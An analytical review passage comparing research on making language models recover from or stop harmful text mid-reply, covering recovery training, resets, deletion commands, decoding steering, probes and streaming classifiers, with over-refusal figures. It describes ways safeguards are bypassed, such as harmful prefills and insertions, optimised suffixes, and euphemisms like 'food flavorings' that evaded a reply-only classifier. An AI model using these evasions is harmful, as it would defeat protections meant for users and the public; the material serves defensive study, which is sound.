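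Lyu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each trained on the same 256 harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. One learned from plain refusals, one from refusals after a 50-token harmful opening, and one from refusals after a selected insertion. The table shows attack success rates when the researchers supplied 50 harmful tokens.

| Safety training | Harmful text after part of a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
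|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from prefills | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| Recovery from insertions | 3.4% | 11.0% |

Both kinds of recovery training helped on both tests, so the ability to recover transfers to some extent, though unevenly. After training on prefills, the model failed about 2.5 times as often when the harmful text came later in the reply. Training on insertions worked about as well against prefills as training on prefills did, since the 2-point difference is within the variation between runs.

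After insertion training, a partial refusal before the harmful text also seems to help the model recover. With ordinary training, the model failed equally often with or without one. With insertion training, it failed on 3.4% of requests when a partial refusal came first and 11.0% when none did. The model may have learned to return to refusing when it sees an earlier refusal. This would help against reversals, which always begin with a refusal.

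The model may instead have learned to detect where harmful text was inserted, which would be less useful. Many harmful spans started abruptly in both the training and the test replies, whereas a natural reversal would probably have a smoother transition. Researchers could check this by testing the trained model on harmful spans that start a new sentence with a natural transition.

The insertion-trained model also recovered less often when the harmful text was longer than in training. With 100 tokens instead of 50, attack success rose to 5.9% for insertions and 21.2% for prefills.

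Insertion training also worked better against insertions in two newer models. With 50 harmful tokens inserted, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 2.5% of the time after insertion training and 23.7% after prefill training. For Gemma-2-9b-it, the rates were 2.1% and 17.0%. Against prefills, the two kinds of training did equally well on Llama (4.2%), but insertion training did worse on Gemma, at 18.1% compared with 13.5%.

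The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit of both kinds of recovery training, because Lyu and colleagues again searched for refusal phrases, which both kinds teach the model to write after harmful text. The scoring doesn't explain the difference between prefill and insertion training, because both used the same refusals.

Insertion training also reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests from HarmBench. But the comparison was with the original Llama 2, so some of the improvement may come from additional practice with refusals. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether selecting the worst position works better than choosing one at random, or report over-refusal or ability scores.

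### Resetting a reply

A recovered reply still contains the harmful text that came before the recovery. Zhang and colleagues designed their reset token to remove that text. A training example consists of a request, the start of an unsafe reply, the reset token and a safe reply. To choose where to cut the unsafe reply, the researchers tried random points until a safety classifier judged the text before the cut to be unsafe. Cutting too early would have taught the model to reset before anything was wrong.

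After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, they used direct preference optimization with two kinds of pairs:

- When the text so far is unsafe, the model should prefer resetting and replying safely to completing the unsafe reply.
- When the text so far is safe, it should prefer completing the safe reply to resetting and replying unsafely.

In the first kind of pair, both replies start with the same unsafe text. The probability of that text cancels out of the comparison, so preference training doesn't directly reward the model for writing it.

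On 1,033 harmful requests with no attack, training with resets reduced the share of unsafe replies from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B, and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B. The higher figures are for models trained on the same data without resets. Supervised fine-tuning alone had little effect because the models hardly ever used the reset token. Llama reset in only 0.2% of replies after fine-tuning alone, and in 49.9% after preference training.

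A model with about 5% unsafe replies should need to reset far less often than that. Many of the resets must have discarded safe text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the model writes only "Sure," before it resets. Unnecessary resets mostly slow the model down, adding about a second on average before the first useful word and lowering the effective writing speed by about 12% on the harmful requests. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

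Developers can adjust the reset rate by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset at each step by about 150, which removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. Subtracting 20 should prevent nearly all resets, yet it only doubled the share of unsafe replies, to about 3%. That is still below the comparison model's 5.2%, so some of the safety improvement apparently didn't depend on resetting.

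Llama's score on a test of conversation quality rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The main evaluation didn't include borderline harmless requests, so it is unclear how often a needless reset leads to a needless refusal. Its harmful requests came from different datasets than the training examples, and the models' answers had no supplied openings, so the evaluation was more natural than most prefill experiments. The models also resisted four kinds of attack better than the comparison models, including one designed to defeat the reset.

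### Deleting part of a reply

A reset discards everything written so far, which is wasteful if one harmful sentence appears after several pages of useful text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel and colleagues) describes a command that lets the model name the type of violation and specify how many tokens to delete. The model then continues from the remaining safe text.

To build training examples, the researchers start with a good, safe reply and insert a harmful passage at a suitable point. They know where the passage begins, so they know how many tokens the model should delete and what should come next. As printed, their formula leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input. This is probably a mistake in the description, because the model would then have nothing to delete.

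The model then practises on its own replies through reinforcement learning. Another language model acts as a critic and determines the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in the reply | −1 |

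These rewards favour deletion even when the model is unsure. Suppose a passage has probability p of being harmful, and the model will continue safely and usefully whether or not it deletes the passage. The average reward is p − 0.5(1 − p) for deleting it and (1 − p) − p for keeping it, so deletion is better when p is above about 43%. The model also gets the same reward for successfully deleting harmful text as for never writing it, so this reward does little to discourage it from writing harmful text in the first place.

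Ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models had attack success rates of 24–28% on harmful requests from real conversations, without any supplied text. Training on the constructed examples alone reduced this to 14–17%, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 1–2%. In an attack that inserts malicious text after a harmless beginning, training reduced the rate from 68–81% to 3–7%. Reinforcement learning added little here, probably because the attack closely resembled the constructed examples.

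The results for optimised suffixes are harder to interpret. The reported attack success rate on AdvBench is 65.6% for the ordinary model and 4.7% for the trained one. But the 65.6% baseline and three others in the same comparison exactly match the figures that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model. If the baselines come from that model, some of the improvement may be due to the difference between the models.

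Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 points. The penalty for deleting safe text should limit needless corrections, but the main results do not measure over-refusal.

### Text the user has already read

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model can reset at any point while writing a reply, and the software removes the discarded text once the reply is complete. Many chat systems display a reply as the model writes it, so a user may read harmful text before the software removes it. To prevent this, the system must show nothing until the reply is complete.

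When a model deletes only a limited number of tokens, a small buffer can hide them without holding back the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* proposes a buffer that briefly holds the most recent tokens before they appear on the screen. If the model deletes 30 tokens and the buffer holds 50, the user never sees the deleted tokens. If it deletes 80, the user may already have read the first 30. At 25 tokens per second, a 50-token buffer delays the display by two seconds. The main results don't include the typical length of the deleted passages, so the necessary buffer size is unknown.

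The trained models still write a good deal of harmful text. When the researchers blocked one model's deletion commands, attack success rose from 1% to 18%. This means about 17% of replies were safe only because the model had deleted something. Blocking deletion only in the middle of replies raised attack success to 7%, so some of the harmful text came well after the opening.

The same experiment points to a weakness in models that anyone can download. A person who runs such a model on their own computer can read the discarded text or block the commands that remove it, so retraction can't keep the text from them. It can still protect users of a service whose provider controls what they see.

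A model that switches to a refusal early enough reveals little harmful information. Yuan and colleagues checked this by counting a reply as a failure if it contained any harmful step or information, even if the model later refused. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. Decoupled Refusal Training therefore usually stopped the model before it gave the user anything harmful. However, its over-refusal rate was very high without the extra *XSTest* examples.

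### Recovery during reasoning

A reasoning model has another chance to recover, because it can start to reason harmfully and still give a safe answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this using their own mistakes. As a model reasons about a request, a separate safety model labels each token. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores the text up to that point. The reasoning model later resumes from the stored text several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer and 0 otherwise. For harmless requests, a refusal also earns 0.

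This method makes better use of rare mistakes than ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a particular piece of unsafe reasoning. A single attempt would usually fail and give the model no recovery to learn from, but eight attempts would include at least one success 57% of the time. However, the model still has to make the mistake first. Before training, two of the three models in the study gave unsafe answers to about half or more of the plain harmful requests, and the method would collect examples more slowly from a safer model.

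The table shows the share of *safe* answers on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The comparison methods were reinforcement learning without stored reasoning and reinforcement learning with fixed harmful openings prepared in advance.

| Model | Before training | No stored reasoning | Fixed openings | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
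| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Training on the model's own mistakes worked much better than training on fixed openings for the two Qwen models, but only slightly better for Llama. Training used plain harmful requests, so disguised requests tested whether the training transferred. The models also recovered reliably from their own unsafe reasoning at different lengths, a test closer to their training.

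They did worse when the harmful intent in the reasoning built up gradually. The two DeepSeek models gave safe answers in 23.5% and 37% of these cases, although the best comparison method reached only 10.5%. If a model's own reversals also develop gradually, for example from a safe alternative that comes too close to the original request, they may be similarly hard to correct.

Self-ReSET had little effect on over-refusal. After training, DeepSeek's Qwen model answered 96.4% of the harmless *XSTest* requests, up from 91.2%, and its Llama model answered 98.4%, up from 96.4%. Qwen3 answered 96.4%, down from 98.8%. All three also scored slightly higher on a difficult mathematics test. Rewarding helpful answers to harmless requests, which made up half of the 3,000 training requests, probably contributed to these results.

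The reward depends only on the final answer, so the training doesn't penalise harmful content in the reasoning, which is still a problem if users can read it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test recovery after harmful text had appeared in the answer, so it is unknown whether the training also helps when a refusal turns harmful partway through.

### Deciding before the reply

Recovery training tries to extend safety beyond a reply's opening. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the opening's strong influence on the rest of the reply. Its models first write a short assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. The aim is to keep the model from starting a harmful reply, especially in long conversations where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages.

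The simpler of their two training rewards uses a rule instead of a judge. The researchers know in advance which training conversations are harmful, so the rule can check whether the model's final decision is correct. The model earns 1 for a correct decision followed by a reply and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn 1 on a harmful conversation by writing "refuse" and stopping. The other version uses a judge to assess the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

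| Model and reward | Safe replies to attacks | Over-refusal, *XSTest* | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The models became much safer but also refused far more harmless requests, particularly on XSB, a second over-refusal test. Average ability scores changed by no more than half a point, but the ability tests bypassed the chat format, so the models didn't write an assessment or a decision. These scores therefore don't measure whether the new format makes ordinary answers worse. On a test of conversation quality that used the new format, both trained Llama models scored lower than the original, while both Qwen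 models scored higher.

The improvement carried over to the three of five safety tests that used kinds of attack not in the training data. Attacks written by people remained the hardest for the rule-trained Llama model, which gave safe replies to 58.5% of them, up from 38.0% before training. All the attacks followed fixed scripts. Ma and colleagues leave open the problem of a real attacker, who could change tactics after each reply.

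The decision was the most important part of the format. When the researchers removed it but kept the assessment, Llama became less safe on every test, and less safe than the original model on attacks written by people. Removing only the assessment harmed safety less but increased over-refusal.

The rule-based reward never checks what the reply contains, so a model that decided to refuse a harmful request and then reversed course and fulfilled it would earn the full reward. Ma and colleagues tested for this problem by forcing the decision to "refuse". Every reply that followed was safe, even before training. This suggests that models rarely reverse an explicit decision to refuse when nobody interferes with the rest of the reply.

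The researchers did not insert harmful text after the decision. Training changed the model's predictions most around the decision, and the effect faded as the reply continued. A written decision to refuse might therefore protect against later harmful text as little as the ordinary refusals did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

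## Steering or stopping a reply while it is being written

Besides training the model, a provider can intervene while it is writing. Some defences change the probabilities of the next token, some make the model reassess its reply, and others stop the reply from outside the model. A defence can catch a mid-reply reversal only if it is still active when the harmful text appears.

### Changing the first tokens

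Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used a more cautious copy of the model to help choose the first two tokens of each reply. They made this "expert" by fine-tuning the original model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the first two steps, the software keeps the tokens that both models rank highly and gives each token v a new score:

score(v) = p_original(v) + α × [p_expert(v) − p_original(v)]

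The software then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Xu and colleagues set α to 3. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The new scores are 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.80 for "I", so the reply will probably open with a refusal. From the third token onwards, the software uses only the original model.

Six kinds of attack on Vicuna, an older open model, succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without this defence and between 0% and 9% with it. Each token took only 7% longer to write. Xu and colleagues steered only the first two tokens because steering the whole reply would have taken more computation and could have made the model too cautious with harmless requests.

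The method therefore depends on the model continuing the refusal by itself. In 31 of 250 replies (12.4%), the model first rejected a harmful request and then agreed to it. That is a high failure rate for a refusal, though Xu and colleagues call these cases rare. The figure probably overstates how often a model abandons a refusal it started without the expert, since the expert added refusal openings to replies where the original model tended to comply. The rate is close to that found by Qi and colleagues, who got harmful replies 16.4% of the time from a base model after supplying the opening "I cannot".

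The attack success rates above would mostly exclude these reversals, because Xu and colleagues counted any reply with a stock refusal phrase as safe. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. With the defence, Vicuna's replies averaged between 1.08 and 1.44 across the six attacks, which is better evidence that most replies stayed safe.

Refusal-gated decoding, by Howard and colleagues, also misses changes later in a reply because it checks only the opening. Head Competition Steering adjusts every token, but its tests ended after 32 tokens.

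### Any-Depth Alignment

Safety training makes models most likely to refuse just after the markers that open the assistant's turn. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues insert the same markers partway through a reply. The model then treats the text so far as a finished message and begins a new one, often with a refusal.

In the "rethinking" version, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the real reply with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the real reply. This requires no extra training.

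The method probably works because it lets the model refuse without breaking off mid-text. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that models rejected factual mistakes more often when the software presented the mistakes as someone else's words.

The second version replaces the trial text with a linear probe. The software adds the markers, reads the model's hidden state at one of them, and stops the reply if the probe classifies it as harmful. The probe separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. Probes at the last word of the reply were less accurate in every model the researchers tested.

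With the rethinking version, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after a 500-token harmful prefill. Without protection, it refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. The researchers couldn't test the probe on Claude because they had no access to its hidden states.

The table compares both versions with other defences for Gemma-2-9b-it. The refusal column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests, each with a 500-token prefill. The last two columns show how often each check wrongly flagged a harmless request.

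| Defence | Refusals after the prefill | False alarms, *XSTest* | Highest false-alarm rate on seven ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its reply is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate filter | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
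| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Gemma trained on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. The check's false alarms add to the model's own mistaken refusals, since Gemma already refused 14.0% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts with no check running.

The rethinking version depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe still reached nearly 100% on that model. Later fine-tuning also weakened the probe much less than it weakened the effects of recovery training. After 50 updates on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 updates.

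In the prefill tests, the same fine-tuned GPT model wrote both the prefills and the harmful replies used to train the probe, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. But the probe also worked on harmful text that Gemma wrote itself, so style can't explain all of the results. Four kinds of attack succeeded more than half the time without the probe and about 2% of the time with it. In that test, the software checked every 25 tokens, and one flag anywhere counted as a successful defence, even if the user had already received a long harmful passage.

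Zhang and colleagues placed their harmful text at the start of the reply and never after a refusal, where the rethinking version might behave oddly. If the software inserts the markers into a safe refusal, the model may well refuse again, because the harmful request is still in the input. The software would then end the reply, possibly cutting off a useful safe alternative. This would prevent some reversals, but only by stopping safe replies along with unsafe ones.

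### Streaming classifiers

A streaming classifier scores a reply as it is being written and can stop it, so the model doesn't have to turn back or, as with trained backtracking, output a delete command. This works well for reversals because, if the classifier stops the reply just as the harmful part begins, the user is left with only the refusal.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a system at Anthropic that can stop a reply while it is being written. They used written rules about permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples, then fine-tuned one language model to screen prompts and another to screen replies. After each token, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if that probability passes a threshold. One high score is enough to end a reply, so the researchers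 gradually changed the training target from the score at each token to the highest score so far.

In a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, about 14% succeeded with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. It increased refusals of ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

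Detecting a harmful reply is useful only if the software then stops it quickly. When human participants attacked the system, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One participant seemed to have found a general way around the defence until the researchers discovered the error.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past a classifier that checked only the reply, for example by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Their new classifier therefore examines the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, a linear probe first checks the model's hidden states throughout the reply, and only suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with that classifier's.

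Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on logits averaged over 16 tokens, because a single odd token could easily trigger it otherwise. Averaging slows the system's reaction. If safe tokens have a logit of −4, harmful tokens have +4, and the threshold is zero, the average passes the threshold only after nine harmful tokens. In use, the system instead takes a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

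The researchers ran the finished system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement is smaller against Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design, which flagged 0.073% of traffic. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as that older design.

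Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the previous version, which had no probe, the expected number was 1.7. The difference is too small to show that the probe made the system harder to attack. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a reversal on a request about fraud or harassment.

Anthropic's newest public models use classifiers too. According to Anthropic's support pages, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 run automated safety checks on every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

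### Accuracy, cost and late harmful text

Running a second language model beside the first can nearly double the time per token. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, reduced this slowdown with ToRA, a small add-on that shares most of its computation with the model writing the reply. They compared it with a separate classifier and a simple probe, after setting each to flag at most 5% or 1% of safe validation replies. Delay is the median number of tokens from the start of the harmful text to the first flag.

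| Method | Caught at 5% | Delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Delay at 1% | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, separate model | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 | 85.9% |
| SingProbe, probe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA, shared computation | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 | 3.5% |

Allowing fewer false alarms made every method slower and more likely to miss harmful replies. The false-alarm limits didn't always hold on new data. With the limit set at 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 8.6% of safe replies from another dataset, and ToRA flagged 8.3%. The accuracy tests used stored replies and only one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

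Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tried to flag harmful replies before the harmful text appears. For each partial reply in their training data, four models wrote four continuations each, and a safety model scored all 16. Their classifier learned to predict the average score. It flagged 92.6% of harmful test replies by the end of the first harmful sentence and another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%.

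Forecasting is less likely to help with a reversal. If a refusal has a 0.1% chance of turning harmful, the correct forecast just before the turn is about 0.1%, which shouldn't trigger the filter. The forecast can rise only after the model has written something that makes harm likely. *FreoStream* (2026), another study of streaming filters, describes their inability to see the rest of the reply as a general weakness.

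The test set used by Kavumba and colleagues also contains very few late failures. In 91% of its 813 replies, the first sentence is already harmful. Zibakhsh and colleagues used the same replies for the table above, so both studies mainly measure how quickly a filter catches a reply that is harmful from the start.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that checks a reply at the end of each sentence. The filter caught 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences. Those sentences are counted from the start of the reply rather than from where the harm begins, so a filter that correctly caught a reversal in the sixth sentence would count as late.

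### Filters for prompts and finished replies

A filter that reads only the prompt runs before the model has written anything, so it can't detect a reversal, but it may prevent one. A model that starts by refusing has usually treated the request as harmful, so a prompt filter with similar standards would often have blocked it. However, blocking the request also prevents the model from refusing politely and offering a safe alternative. A prompt filter can also miss a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful reply, and probes trained on one kind of prompt may fail on another. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones.

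A filter that runs on finished replies can check the whole text, including any harmful part after a refusal. But as with resets, the provider has to hold back the complete reply to keep harmful text from the user. At 25 tokens per second, the user waits 12 seconds for a 300-token reply.

Filters designed for finished replies work poorly on partial ones. Yu and colleagues measured how often filters flagged a safe reply at any point while it was being revealed. Averaged over five test sets, the rate was 18.5% for a version of Qwen3Guard designed for complete text, 9.3% for its streaming version and 7.4% for their own filter. The gap between the last two is modest, so it only weakly supports their argument that checking every token produces unstable decisions.

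### How often to check

Frequent checks stop harmful text sooner but give a filter more chances to stop a safe reply by mistake. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens at 25 tokens per second and pauses for 25 milliseconds at each check, about as long as a check took in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Each check has a 90% chance of catching harmful text already written and a 0.1% chance of flagging safe text. The checks are independent, and harmful text starts at a random point between two checks and continues until a check catches it.

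With a check every k tokens, the model writes an average of (k + 1)/2 harmful tokens before the next check. If each check has a 10% chance of missing the harm, missed checks add another k × 0.1/0.9 tokens on average.

| Check every | Harmful tokens before the stop | Safe replies stopped by mistake | Total added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.1 | 26% | 7.5 seconds |
| 25 tokens | 16 | 1.2% | 0.3 seconds |
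| 100 tokens | 62 | 0.3% | 0.08 seconds |

Checking every token while stopping only 1.2% of safe replies would require lowering the false-alarm rate per check to about 0.004%. A stricter threshold could achieve that but would also miss more harmful text, as in Zibakhsh and colleagues' comparison.

The example exaggerates the difference between the rows. Neighbouring checks cover almost the same text, so their mistakes tend to occur together, and checking every token would stop fewer than 26% of safe replies. Checking every token would also usually take more than 1.1 tokens to catch the harm, because the first harmful token gives a filter very little evidence.

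A buffer like the one proposed for deleted text helps here too. If the system displays each batch of 25 tokens only after checking it, the average number of harmful tokens released falls from 16 to 1.6, and the user waits an extra second for the first words.

The model also doesn't have to pause for each check. In Yu and colleagues' system, the filter reads one sentence while the model writes the next. Their average reply had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because the user waited only for the last check. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays from stored replies, so a busy service could be slower.

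Checking a reply sentence by sentence also works well for reversals if models usually change course at the start of a new sentence, which seems likely. The system could then show the refusal and withhold the first harmful sentence.

### Access to the model and evidence on reversals

The defences differ in how much control they need over the model.

| Defence | Access needed | Active late in the reply? |
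|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Weights to train the expert, and control of decoding | No |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Ability to insert turn markers into a reply | Yes |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Hidden states and control of decoding | Yes |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Hidden states, the text, and ability to stop the reply | Yes |
| SentGuard | The text, and ability to delay or stop it | Yes |

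A company that builds on another company's model can add a text filter like SentGuard, because it controls what its own users see. It probably can't add the rethinking check to Claude models that reject prefills. People who run a model on their own computers can switch off any of these defences, as they can with trained backtracking.

None of these studies was designed to test spontaneous reversals. Xu and colleagues' 31 cases come closest, but SafeDecoding had steered the opening of those replies and failed to prevent the reversals. Any-Depth Alignment's main test supplied the harmful text, and its attack tests did not separate reversals from replies that complied from the start. In the automated attack tests of both versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a language model removed refusals from the count of successful attacks and may have removed some replies that refused first and then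 complied.

Researchers could test streaming filters directly by feeding each one replies like Xu and colleagues' 31, one token at a time, and counting the harmful tokens released before the filter stops the reply. The test would also need to include ordinary refusals that end in a safe alternative, because otherwise a filter that stopped every reply at "However" would get a perfect score.
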